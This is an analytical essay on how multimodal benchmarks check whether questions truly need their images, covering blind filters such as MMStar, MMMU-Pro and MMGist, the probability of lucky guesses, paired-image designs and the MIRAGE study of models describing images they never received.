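With descriptions of up to 1,024 tokens, GPT-4.1 keeps about 91% of its accuracy on MMMU, 88% on MMMU-Pro and 66% on the maps. A crowded picture isn't necessarily hard to describe. The infographic descriptions were longer than the map descriptions, averaging 76% of the limit compared with 63%, yet GPT-4.1 lost almost no accuracy on the infographics.

At 64 tokens the order is reversed, and the values can't mean what the definition suggests. An index of 0.917 on MMMU implies that accuracy with the description is at most 8.3%, below the roughly 22% that random choice scores. GPT-4.1 probably declined to answer when the description had too little detail, or the set-up cut its answers short. If either problem persists to some extent at 1,024 tokens, it inflates the index there too.

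A low index can occur because the caption supplies most of what the model needs from the image, or because the model can answer many questions with neither. Suppose a model scores 70% with the image, 63.5% with a caption and 50% with neither. The image adds 20 points to the blind score and the caption adds 13.5, about two thirds as much, yet the index is only 0.093, which suggests that the caption is almost a complete substitute. Reporting blind accuracy next to the index would distinguish the two causes.

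A high index is ambiguous as well, since GPT-4.1 may describe maps badly. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using flowcharts that a program drew from source text, because the source is a complete and correct text version of the chart. The test had 720 questions about 240 charts, such as which boxes directly follow D or how many arrows are on the shortest path from one box to another. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B answered 27.2 to 28.8% correctly from the image (depending on how 11 missing responses are counted), 22.8% from a text version it had extracted without seeing the question, and 87.1% from the source.

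So these flowcharts can be put into text almost completely, but the model can't do it. The Visual Dependency Index would not show this. Calculated from the accuracies with the image and with the extracted text, it is between 0.16 and 0.21, which is higher than for MMMU and would wrongly suggest that flowcharts are hard to describe in text.

The comparison somewhat favors the source, which names relations that the chart may not print. The answer to 124 of the questions was the label "connectedTo", and the solver got 123 of these right from the source and none from the image. When these questions are excluded, the solver still gets about 85% right with the source and 33 to 35% without it. The source and the extracted text also use different formats, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

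Bad formatting explains little of the accuracy gap between the extracted text and the source. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the extractions that had produced invalid files, the number of valid files rose from 196 to 238 of 240, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. The gap grew from 38.8 points on charts with at most ten boxes to 85.2 on those with 21 to 40. On separate sets of program flowcharts and logic circuits, however, the same repair brought accuracy with the extracted text close to perfect, about level with the image. A model's ability to caption a diagram can therefore vary widely even between kinds of flowchart.

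Small errors also matter more than overall accuracy suggests. Changing one arrow in the source reduced accuracy to almost zero when the answer depended on that arrow and mostly left it intact otherwise. A captioner who hasn't seen the question can't know which arrow the answer will depend on.

Models sometimes reason better from text than from the picture. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026), which describes the winning entry in a physics competition, tests a fixed reasoning system with different inputs. On problems given purely as images, the system solved 54.0% from the image alone, 71.0% from a text version transcribed by another component, and 73.5% from both. Adding the image to the transcription raised the score by only 2.5 points.

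### Weak perception or weak reasoning

When a score drops because information has moved into the picture, the model may have misread the picture, or it may have read it correctly but reasoned badly. A two-pass test helps distinguish these cases: the model writes down what the picture shows, then solves the problem from its own notes without the picture. If accuracy recovers, the model read the picture well enough. If accuracy stays low but a correct description raises it, the main fault is in perception. The flowcharts fit this second pattern.

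For printed text, the evidence points the other way. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary text benchmarks into images and tested seven models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with typed text and 30.7% with the image, but 94.8% from the image in two passes, so it could evidently read the problems. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the problem and the instruction were both in the image, but 4.5% when the problem was in the image and the instruction was typed, a drop too large to come from a change in its ability to read.

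Most models gave answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when the input was an image, and skipped the working. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the solutions those models had written for the typed problems, paired with the images, and accuracy with images rose to the level of typed text or above. This adds a third explanation for lower accuracy with images, besides weak perception and weak reasoning. The model can perceive and reason well enough, but the image makes it less likely to reason step by step.

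The effect isn't universal. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on GSM8K from images than from typed text. It also fell from 96.5% to 68.2% in two passes, but transcription can introduce its own errors, so a poor two-pass result doesn't prove poor perception. In *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026), a Claude model without extended thinking solved all 80 problems from a legible image of the text but only 82.5% of them from the text itself, where it made small arithmetic errors.

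Models can also often extract the values they need from bar charts and other data charts, which takes more than reading print. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits each chart question into three tests: extract the two values needed, compute the answer from the correct values without the chart, and answer directly from the chart. Qwen3.5-9B passed the first on 88.1% of questions, the second on 99.5% and the third on only 65.6%. Across five models, 40.2 to 75.6% of the wrong direct answers were on questions where the model passed both other tests.

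Many of these failures seem to come from a habit of answering too quickly. On two other types of question, Qwen3.5-9B wrote brief calculations when answering directly and had no such failures. Training the models to write the values before the answer fixed more than 90% of the failures, but even training on answers alone fixed 58.5 to 82.5% of them on the chart questions. Wang and colleagues generated these questions from templates. On 443 questions that people wrote, the failures made up only 23.0% of one model's errors and 13.3% of another's, so perception probably matters more in ordinary use.

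Perception is the weak point in some tasks. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the variables in equations with icons, which the solver had to count to get the coefficients. Models that solved the typed equations failed on the pictures, mainly because they miscounted the icons. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of school maths problems, audited 83 items and found that models without extended reasoning failed mostly by misreading the figure.

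The errors on MMMU-Pro are harder to interpret. Yue and colleagues classified 60 of GPT-4o's mistakes in the Vision setting and attributed 46% to reasoning, compared with 26% on the original MMMU. Some of the increase may come from GPT-4o writing out less of its reasoning, rather than from difficulty reasoning over images. Its responses in the Vision setting were shorter and more of their content was description, and a model that skips its working will make reasoning errors it could have avoided.

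Newer models differ in whether they do better with a figure or with a written description of it. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, compares real figures with descriptions that its authors wrote by hand. On whole problems, GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the figures than with the descriptions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored 0.4 to 2.0 points higher. The paper attributes the difference to how well each model sees. That explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 5 very well, because its score for single steps was 3.2 points higher with the figures, even though its score on whole problems was 7.7 points lower. If it were simply misreading the figures, its single-step score should have fallen too.

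## Discarding items that models answer without the image

MathVerse changes the wording of a problem until the solver needs the diagram. The other method is to keep the wording, give the question to language models without its image, and discard the question if they answer correctly. A model used this way is a text-only inspector, whether it accepts only text or is a multimodal model run without the image.

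Discarding items that models answer without the image takes little effort and works in any subject. But it shows only whether certain models found the right answer without the image, which doesn't establish whether the item needs it. A model can guess correctly, or fail even when the text contains everything it needs.

### Building MMStar

MMStar comes from the paper *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* Its designers pooled 22,401 items from six existing benchmarks. Two of these, MMBench and SEED-Bench, use mainly natural images, and the other four (MMMU, ScienceQA, AI2D and MathVista) cover scientific and technical subjects. The designers then cut the pool down in three steps:

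1. Eight language models answered every question without its image. Two were commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, and six were open models with 20 to 72 billion parameters. The open models saw two worked examples first, to reduce refusals and formatting errors.
2. The designers counted how many of the eight models got each item right, and kept the item if the count was two or lower. This left 11,607 items, about 52% of the pool.
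3. Sixteen multimodal models answered the remaining items with the images, which gave each item a difficulty level. Three experts then chose 1,500 items by hand. They checked that each answer depended on the image and that most items required advanced skills, and they took 250 items for each of six abilities, from recognising a scene to mathematics.

On 57.2% of the ScienceQA items and 46.2% of the AI2D items, at least six of the eight models answered correctly without the image.

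All eight inspectors were language models without multimodal training, so the filter could easily miss items that had leaked into multimodal training data. The experts couldn't catch these either, because nobody can tell from reading a question whether a model has memorised it.

### Multimodal gain and multimodal leakage

The paper therefore adds two measures that anyone can calculate for a given model and benchmark:

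Multimodal gain = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

Multimodal leakage = accuracy without images − accuracy of the underlying language model (or 0 if this is negative)

The gain is meant to measure how much multimodal training helps. The leakage is meant to measure how many test items the model learned during that training, since a model tested without the images shouldn't do better than the language model it was built from.

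On MMStar, GPT-4V scored 57.1% with high-resolution images and 13.5% without them. GPT-4 Turbo, which the paper treats as GPT-4V's language base, scored 12.2%. GPT-4V's gain is 57.1 − 13.5 = 43.6 points, the highest of any model tested, and its leakage is 13.5 − 12.2 = 1.3 points.

Without images, GPT-4V scored 11 points below the 24.6% that random choice gets on MMStar. The main reason is probably that it often refused to answer, which counts as a mistake. GPT-4 Turbo's scores by category fit this explanation. It got 25.6% on mathematics but only 2.4% on questions about an image's overall style, scene or mood, where random choice gets 23.7%. The paper also mentions refusals when it explains why Qwen1.5-1.8B, the smallest language model in the comparison, had the highest score (26.4%).

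The filter also lowers some of these scores, because GPT-4 Turbo was one of the inspectors. At most two of the eight inspectors got each MMStar item right, so if they give the same answers again, their average accuracy can't exceed 25%. It was 19.4%. The paper presents the near-chance scores of 22 language models as confirmation that MMStar needs its images, but the filter almost guaranteed that result for the eight inspectors. The other 14 models are better evidence, although none has more than 13 billion parameters, so they can probably answer few questions that the inspectors can't.

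If GPT-4V had guessed at random when it was tested without images, it would have scored about 24.6%, and its gain from images would have been 32.5 points instead of 43.6. So about 11 points of its gain come from scoring below chance without images, rather than from how well it uses them.

This can distort comparisons between models. InternLM-XComposer2 scored 55.4% with images, 1.7 points less than GPT-4V, but its gain from images was 15.5 points lower because it scored 27.3% without them. If we count any score below chance as chance, the difference in gain shrinks to 4.4 points.

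Leakage has a similar problem. Monkey-Chat has the highest leakage on MMStar, 17.6 points in one of the paper's tables and 11.1 in another. Without images it scored 24.8%, almost exactly the score from random guessing, while its language base, Qwen-7B, scored 7.2%. A model that had memorised part of the test should do better than chance. The gap seems to arise only because Monkey-Chat learned to pick an option where Qwen-7B gave no usable answer. Of the 16 multimodal models, only InternLM-XComposer2 scored clearly above chance without images, and only by 2.7 points.

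The two measures work better when models try to answer. On MMMU, GPT-4V scored 45.1% without images and 53.6% with them, a gain of 8.5 points. The average gain across the 16 models was 5.8 points on MMMU and 20.0 on MMStar. The paper attributes the low gain on MMMU to a lack of overlap with the models' training data. A simpler explanation, at least for GPT-4V, is that it could already answer almost half of the questions without the images.

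### Later filters

Refusals also weaken the filter, because a refusal counts as a failure and so makes the item more likely to survive. Yue and colleagues avoided this in building MMMU-Pro by requiring an answer even when a model's output stated that the image was necessary. Four open text-only models each answered every MMMU question ten times. Yue and colleagues removed a question if at least three of the four models answered it correctly more than five times. They then drew 60 of the remaining questions for each of 30 subjects, 1,800 in total. Human experts later discarded 70 of these, mostly because the question had no clear connection to its image.

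Hao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?*, argue that such a filter still keeps items in which the image has to be read only once. Their example, adapted from MathVista, asks whether a pictured function is even or odd. The question can't be answered without the image, but the image contains the function's formula, so a model can copy the formula and do the rest in text, which makes the item caption-sufficient. For their benchmark, EMMA, they therefore gave three models each question with a caption written by GPT-4o. Each model tried each item ten times, and they removed the item if any model was right at least five times.

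After filtering all the relevant benchmarks they knew of, Hao and colleagues had only 80 physics problems and 20 chemistry problems left, and they had to collect or write most of EMMA themselves. Of its 2,788 questions, 1,796 are new.

An item may pass this filter even though its image is easy to describe in words. GPT-4o may have misread the picture or left out the one detail that mattered, as captioners often did with the flowcharts in the previous section. The problem may also be too hard for the three inspectors even with a perfect description. No filter of this kind can distinguish an item that needs its image from one that is too hard for the inspectors. A designer could check this by giving the same inspectors the image, or a correct description of it, and seeing whether they can solve the item.

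In *MMReason*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply a much stricter rule. They started with 2,941 questions, of which 2,185 came from MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MMStar and M³CoT. They made multiple-choice questions open-ended if the answer was unique, such as a number or a chemical compound, and dropped questions like "Which of the following statements is correct?" Four multimodal models, including GPT-4o, then answered the questions without the images in two rounds. The researchers removed any question that a model answered correctly in either round. This left 1,384 questions, 47% of the original set. MMReason is also a step-level benchmark. Many of its questions have written solutions, which a judge uses to score the model's steps.

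The size of this cut is hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the paper. Before filtering, the four models answered 6.5%, 7.2%, 9.4% and 13.4% of the questions without images. Even if no two models solved the same question, one round could remove at most 36.5% of the questions. The second round would have had to remove at least a quarter of the rest to reach the total of 53%, although all four models had just failed those questions. The same models scored below 1% after filtering, so retrying produced few new correct answers. Either the filter ran with different settings from the evaluation, or some questions were dropped for other reasons.

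The most recent filter is from *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, June 2026), which pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks. Five multimodal models (GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) each answered every question eight times without the image. *MMGist* removed an item if the models' average accuracy on it was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the pool. The models' accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU.

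Yuan and colleagues then removed items that nearly every model could solve with the image, which left 8,831, and checked those for defects. Checking for defects is useful after any blind filter. If an item's answer key is wrong, models answering without the image will rarely match it, so the item passes. It then looks like a hard visual problem, because models are marked wrong even with the image. With the help of five models and human experts, Yuan and colleagues found that 1,569 of the 8,831 items (17.8%) had wrong keys, ambiguous questions or answers that the scoring software couldn't reliably match. The remaining 7,262 items make up MMGist. Of the MMMU items, 15.7% passed all three steps, compared with 96.0% of those from ZeroBench, a benchmark of very hard visual puzzles.

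The selection hardly changed the ranking of the 27 models that Yuan and colleagues tested. The rank correlation between the full pool and MMGist is 0.98, although the average score fell by 20.3 points. Removing items that the inspectors could answer did not consistently lower the inspectors' own ranks. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places and GPT-5-Mini two, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed where it was and the other two inspectors rose.

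### What guessing does to a filter

Suppose an item has four options and can't be answered without its image, and every inspector guesses at random. Under MMStar's rule there are eight guesses, each with a 25% chance of being right. The probability that exactly k of them are right is

P(k) = C(8, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(8−k)

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k inspectors out of eight. This gives 10.0% for no correct guesses, 26.7% for one and 31.1% for two. The item therefore survives with a probability of 67.9%, and the filter discards it with a probability of 32.1%. A stricter limit would make this worse. If MMStar had allowed only one correct answer, it would have lost 63% of such items, and if it had allowed none, 90%.

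The table applies the same calculation to the other rules. The third column is for a model that makes a new random guess on every try, and the fourth is for a model that picks an option once and repeats it.

| Benchmark | An item is removed if | Good items lost, new guess each time | Good items lost, same guess each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | at least 3 of 8 inspectors are right | 32.1% | 32.1% |
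| MMMU-Pro | at least 3 of 4 are right in 6 or more of 10 tries | 0.003% | 5.1% |
| EMMA | any of 3 is right in 5 or more of 10 tries | 21.7% | 57.8% |
| MMReason | any of 4 is right in either of 2 rounds | 90.0% | 68.4% |
| MMGist | the average over 5 inspectors and 8 tries is above 50% | 0.02% | 10.4% |

Repeated tries protect against luck only if the guesses vary. A model that slightly favors option B may choose it in all ten tries, which then protect no better than one. Different models may also favor the same option. If all the inspecting models made the same guess on every try, each of these rules would discard 25% of the good items.

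The calculation also explains why MMGist has a separate threshold for yes/no questions. Random guessing would remove about 44% of them at a threshold of 50%, but removes almost none at 80%.

The 90% figure for MMReason is hypothetical because its questions are not multiple-choice. If a blind guess at an open-ended answer is right 1% of the time, the rule discards only about 8% of good items, so MMReason can remove a question after a single correct answer.

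Removing the options doesn't help if the text leaves only a few possible answers. In the parallel-lines problem, a solver without the diagram knows that angle 2 is either 50 or 130 degrees. If the inspectors choose between these at random, MMReason's rule removes the problem more than 99% of the time and MMStar's 86% of the time, even though the diagram is needed to determine the answer. Removing such a problem has some benefit, since a model that ignored the diagram would still get it right half the time. But geometry has many problems in which two angles are either equal or add up to 180 degrees, and a strict filter will remove most of them.

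We can estimate how many good items, meaning those that need the image, MMStar lost to correct guesses. Suppose that the inspectors guessed on every item they couldn't otherwise answer, that all items had four options, and that every surviving item needed its image. Then 11,607 of about 17,100 good items survived, and the filter discarded the other 5,500 or so, which would be about half of everything it removed. The actual number is probably lower, because inspectors that refuse to answer can't guess correctly. The loss also mattered little for MMStar, since its designers needed only 1,500 items. It would matter more for EMMA, which had only 100 physics and chemistry problems left.

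A filter that rarely discards good items tends to keep more bad ones. If two of a filter's models can answer a question without its image and the others guess, MMStar keeps the question only when the six other models all guess wrong, which happens 17.8% of the time. MMMU-Pro keeps it about 96% of the time if its other two models guess anew on each try. Its rule was designed to find questions that most language models can answer, so it usually keeps questions that only the best ones can answer.

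Options cause problems besides lucky guesses. When Yao and colleagues removed them from MathVista but left the images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 40.8%. Some of this drop may have occurred only because options also show a solver how to round or phrase the answer. But in one case, a model given no options still answered with an option letter, which strongly suggests that it had been trained on the question.

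### Pairs of images

*The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) relies on people instead of inspectors. Its benchmark, HC-M3D, has 1,851 multiple-choice items, mostly in plane geometry. Almost half come from GeoQA, where images made very little difference. GPT-4o scored 57.7% without them and 58.9% with them.

The annotators first decided whether a solver needed the image. If not, they rewrote the problem, either by cutting text that repeated the image or by changing both the text and the image. For example, one problem says that the bisectors of angles B and C in triangle ABC meet at O and that angle A is 110 degrees, and asks for angle BOC. Anyone can draw this figure from the text, so the annotators had to rewrite the problem. This method is close to what MathVerse does, except that the annotators changed only the items that failed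 the check.

In the second step, they tried to make a similar image that gave the same question a different correct answer. If that wasn't possible, they could change the options as well. In one item, A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, angle BOC is 100 degrees, and the task is to find angle BAC. Moving A from the longer arc between B and C to the shorter one changes the answer from 50 degrees to 130, while the text stays the same.

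This applies the method of VQA v2 to geometry. Goyal and colleagues had to search for a suitable second photograph, whereas annotators can redraw a geometry diagram. Even so, the annotators made a second image for only 429 questions, and Liu and colleagues describe the work as slow and expensive.

For these 429 questions, as with the pairs in VQA v2, a model that ignores the image gets at most one item in each pair right, whatever it has memorised. Its accuracy on the paired items therefore can't be above 50%, and this protection against blind answering doesn't depend on any inspector.

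The share of pairs with two correct answers is therefore the most informative result. GPT-4o got 45.8% of the paired items right, which a model could also do without seeing the images. It got both items right in 19.1% of the pairs, compared with about 6% for random guessing among four options. In just over half of the pairs, it got exactly one right. In 42.0% of the pairs, it gave the same answer for both images, which is always wrong for at least one of them. In one such pair, the second diagram swaps the points G and H, and GPT-4o answered 97 degrees for angle H both times. Six of the nine models tested repeated their answer in more than half of the pairs.

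A model may repeat its answer because it looked at both diagrams and missed a small difference, so a repeated answer doesn't always mean that it ignored the image. But the rate of repeated answers does depend on how a model was trained. MultiMath, a model for visual mathematics, repeated its answer in 56.9% of the pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained it on the same mathematics problems without their images, the rate rose to 67.4%, and the share of pairs with two correct answers fell from 16.6% to 10.3%.

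Liu and colleagues argue that their approach is also easier to control than MathVerse's. MathVerse annotators have to decide which information belongs in the text and which in the diagram, and these decisions can be ambiguous. HC-M3D annotators only have to confirm that the new image changes the answer. This advantage applies only to the pairs; for the other 993 items, HC-M3D depends on the annotators' judgement that the image is necessary.

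### Labels for the role of the image

Another option is to keep every item and label what its image contributes. In *Seeing Is Solving*, a researcher labelled 541 middle-school maths problems from a published curriculum, each with one image. The image is "required" if it provides at least one fact without which the problem has no unique solution. It is "useful" if the text is enough but the image helps, and "not required" if the text is enough and the image adds nothing important. A fourth label, "insufficient", covers the rest.

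In the final count, 376 of the problems, or about 70%, required their image. The image was useful in another 122 and not required in 26, and 17 problems were in the catch-all group.

Under these definitions, a solver who has to guess a value or choose between several diagrams that fit the text hasn't solved the problem from the text alone. So the parallel-lines problem requires its image, even though a strict filter would probably discard it.

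Models still helped with the labelling, but the researcher made the decisions. Six multimodal models tried each "required" problem three times without its image. A single correct answer flagged the problem for the researcher, who reread the text to check whether it contained everything needed. Only six problems moved from "required" to "useful". The other flagged problems kept their label, because the models had been lucky or had made an assumption that happened to be right. This avoids the losses in the table of filters above, since a lucky guess leads to a few minutes of human review instead of removing the item.

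The labels are not completely reliable. A second person independently labelled 153 of the problems and chose the same one of the four labels for 71.9% of them. Agreement rises to 88.2% when only the distinction between "required" and the other three labels counts. That distinction is the one that matters for a benchmark meant to contain only items that need the image, but the two labellers still disagreed on about one problem in eight.

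Without the images, the six models answered the "required" problems correctly in 0.9 to 2.7% of attempts. The answer format let them declare a problem unsolvable, and they did so in 95 to 99% of attempts. The low score therefore mostly reflects refusals, as with GPT-4V on MMStar, and doesn't show that the problems are almost impossible to guess. Here refusing was the correct response, and the study reports refusals separately from wrong answers, so readers can see which explains the score.

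A label also can't show whether a model has memorised an item. The curriculum is public, and the study does not rule out that some of the problems were in the models' training data. If a model recalls the answer to a problem that requires its image, the label "required" is still correct, but the model's score on that problem doesn't show whether it can read the diagram. An inspector could detect this if it had memorised the same problem.

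## Why filtered benchmarks can still be answered blind

MMMU-Pro kept only questions that at least two of four text-only models usually got wrong, but newer models can still answer many of them without the images. In March 2026, the Stanford University paper *MIRAGE* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) right blind, compared with 76.0% when it had the images.

Some of the 829 correct answers must be lucky guesses. The number depends on how many options each question has, which Yue and colleagues raised from four to ten, although *MIRAGE* describes its version as having four. With four options, a model that can answer 529 questions from the text and guesses the rest will get about 829 right. With ten options, it would have to answer about 730 from the text to get the same score. So GPT-5.1 could apparently answer 31 to 42% of the filtered questions without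 luck. The models used for filtering were open models from 2024, which presumably had less knowledge than GPT-5.1. The questions have also been public since then, so GPT-5.1 may have memorised some.

### Describing an image that isn't there

The Stanford researchers left out the image without telling the model, whereas blind tests commonly tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. They first tested 200 questions from 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt. The researchers counted a response that did neither as a mirage, their term for an answer that describes an image the model never received.

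All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate with the number BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When given a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time.

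The researchers then ran four models on six benchmarks, using the usual prompts that refer to an image or video but not supplying the image or video itself. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological and three were general, including two on video. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. The figure varied from 60 to 99% between benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

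These percentages are blind accuracy divided by normal accuracy, so they include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would score about 50% blind, which is 71% of its normal accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 kept 63%. If we assume four options per question and subtract the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores, it kept 45%, which is still high for a benchmark that had already gone through a blind filter.

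### Why telling a model to guess hides items

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested with an extra sentence in the prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with the sentence in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

*MIRAGE* infers that the model has two ways of answering. When it is told that the image is missing, it answers cautiously, from what the question explicitly supports. When it isn't told, it writes as if it could see the image, and its invented description draws on patterns that it wouldn't otherwise use.

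This could help because people write benchmark questions while looking at the picture, so the wording hints at what it shows, as with the clock towers in VQA. A model that imagines a typical picture for the question may get the important detail right, while a model told to guess may pick the option that is most common overall. But the study only compares accuracies, so it can't confirm this explanation. The extra sentence also asked GPT-5.1 to give a reason for its choice, which may have changed its answers too.

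Whatever the cause, an inspector told to guess will fail some items that the same model could answer without the image under the normal prompt, and the filter will keep them. Models tested on the finished benchmark get the normal prompt, so they may answer these items from the text and get credit for using the image.

An inspector should receive exactly the prompt that the benchmark will use, with only the image removed, because small details in the prompt can change blind accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA and the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something about these datasets in training.

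Under the normal prompt, some models refuse to answer when the image is missing, as GPT-4V often did on MMStar. A designer can therefore run both prompts and examine any item that a model answers reliably under either.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers directly from the wording. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. To look for signs of this, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of two open models to predict whether a response with the image was nearly the same as the response without it.

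The basic probes were right 72 to 75% of the time on VQA-RAD, where guessing would give 50%, and 57 to 68% of the time on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the probes do worse on the latter two because both kinds of mirage occur in them, while VQA-RAD has mostly false pictures. GPT-5-mini's ratings fit this explanation. Among the questions that led to mirages, it rated the image as necessary for a person to answer 98% of those in VQA-RAD, 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA.

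The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis, and the evidence is indirect. Their most accurate probes reached 97% using the difference between the activations with and without the image. But the labels also came from comparing the responses with and without the image, so they were easy to predict from that difference.

If the hypothesis is right, removing clues from the text may not stop a model from inventing pictures. The distinction matters less for finding bad items, because a model without an image can invent a picture only from the prompt and its training. An inspector with the normal prompt can therefore expose both kinds.

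### Training a text-only model on the questions

An inspector that hasn't seen a benchmark before can miss patterns that run through the whole set, such as an answer that is correct unusually often. A model trained on similar questions can learn these patterns. To see how much a model can learn this way, the Stanford researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 public training questions and answers from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They did not give the model the X-rays.

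On test questions it hadn't seen, this small model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations, some of which the researchers could not tell apart from the reference explanations. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

The result shows that the wording and options of ReXVQA contain enough regularities for a model to score higher without the X-rays than trained doctors do by looking at them. Because the model never saw an X-ray, its score doesn't measure medical skill. The comparison with doctors was also unequal, since the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. A multimodal model that trains on the public set could learn the same regularities and appear to have become better at radiology.

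Most multimodal benchmarks have no training set, so Brown and colleagues propose that designers train a model on the test questions before releasing the benchmark. They split the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with a different part held out each time, so the model answers every question without having trained on it. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model assigned to the correct option. For questions with numerical answers, it measures how close the model's answer was to the correct one.

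| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are largest for VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the correct answer in none of the 42 that mention one. An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns. Training raised Qwen2-7B's score by 13.6 points on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and by 5.4 points on MMStar. Its scores before training were about the same (25.5 and 24.2), which alone would suggest that both benchmarks need their images equally.

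On MMMU, by contrast, training barely helped, although GPT-4o can answer more than half of the multiple-choice questions blind. Brown and colleagues conclude that models do this mostly by using knowledge they already have. The same is probably true of GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, since that benchmark takes its questions from MMMU. A stronger text-only model might still find patterns in MMMU that Qwen2-7B missed.

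The same method scores each question by how easily the trained model answers it, so a designer can rewrite or remove the easiest ones. For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues used handwritten filters based on answer statistics to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They then tested LLaVA-Video-7B, which they had trained on similar questions. Its blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

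Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the growth came from choosing the right questions. An automatic version of the method brought the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions on which training had helped most did no better than removing 100 at random, as expected if models use knowledge to answer those questions blind.

### Removing every item that any model answered blind

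*MIRAGE* proposes a much simpler remedy called B-Clean. Unlike the filters behind MMStar and MMMU-Pro, it uses the models under comparison as their own inspectors:

1. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images, under the normal prompt.
2. The researchers remove every item that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. If they wish, they also train a text-only model on the removed items and any training set, and remove the items that it answers correctly. The Stanford researchers skipped this step.
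4. All the models answer the remaining items with the images.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after cleaning.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,730 → 428 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,042 → 240 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

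B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, and most of the scores fell sharply. But it removes an item after a single correct answer, which may be a guess, so we can't conclude from these results that three quarters of the items don't need their images, or that the models are much worse at using images than their original scores suggest.

Suppose every item needs its image and three models guess at random. B-Clean keeps an item only if all three guess wrong, which has a probability of 0.75³, or 42%, with four options and 0.8³, or 51%, with five. It would therefore remove about half of the items or more, even from a benchmark where every item needs its image. According to *MIRAGE*, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA have five options. B-Clean kept 25.7% and 23.0% of their items, respectively, about half the share expected from random guessing. On MMMU-Pro it kept 24.7%, compared with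 an expected 42% for guessing among four options or 73% among ten.

The models therefore did find many answers in the text, but much of the loss was due to luck. If image-dependent items in MicroVQA had a 51% chance of surviving and all other items were removed, the 240 items that B-Clean kept would come from about 470 image-dependent items, or 45% of the benchmark.

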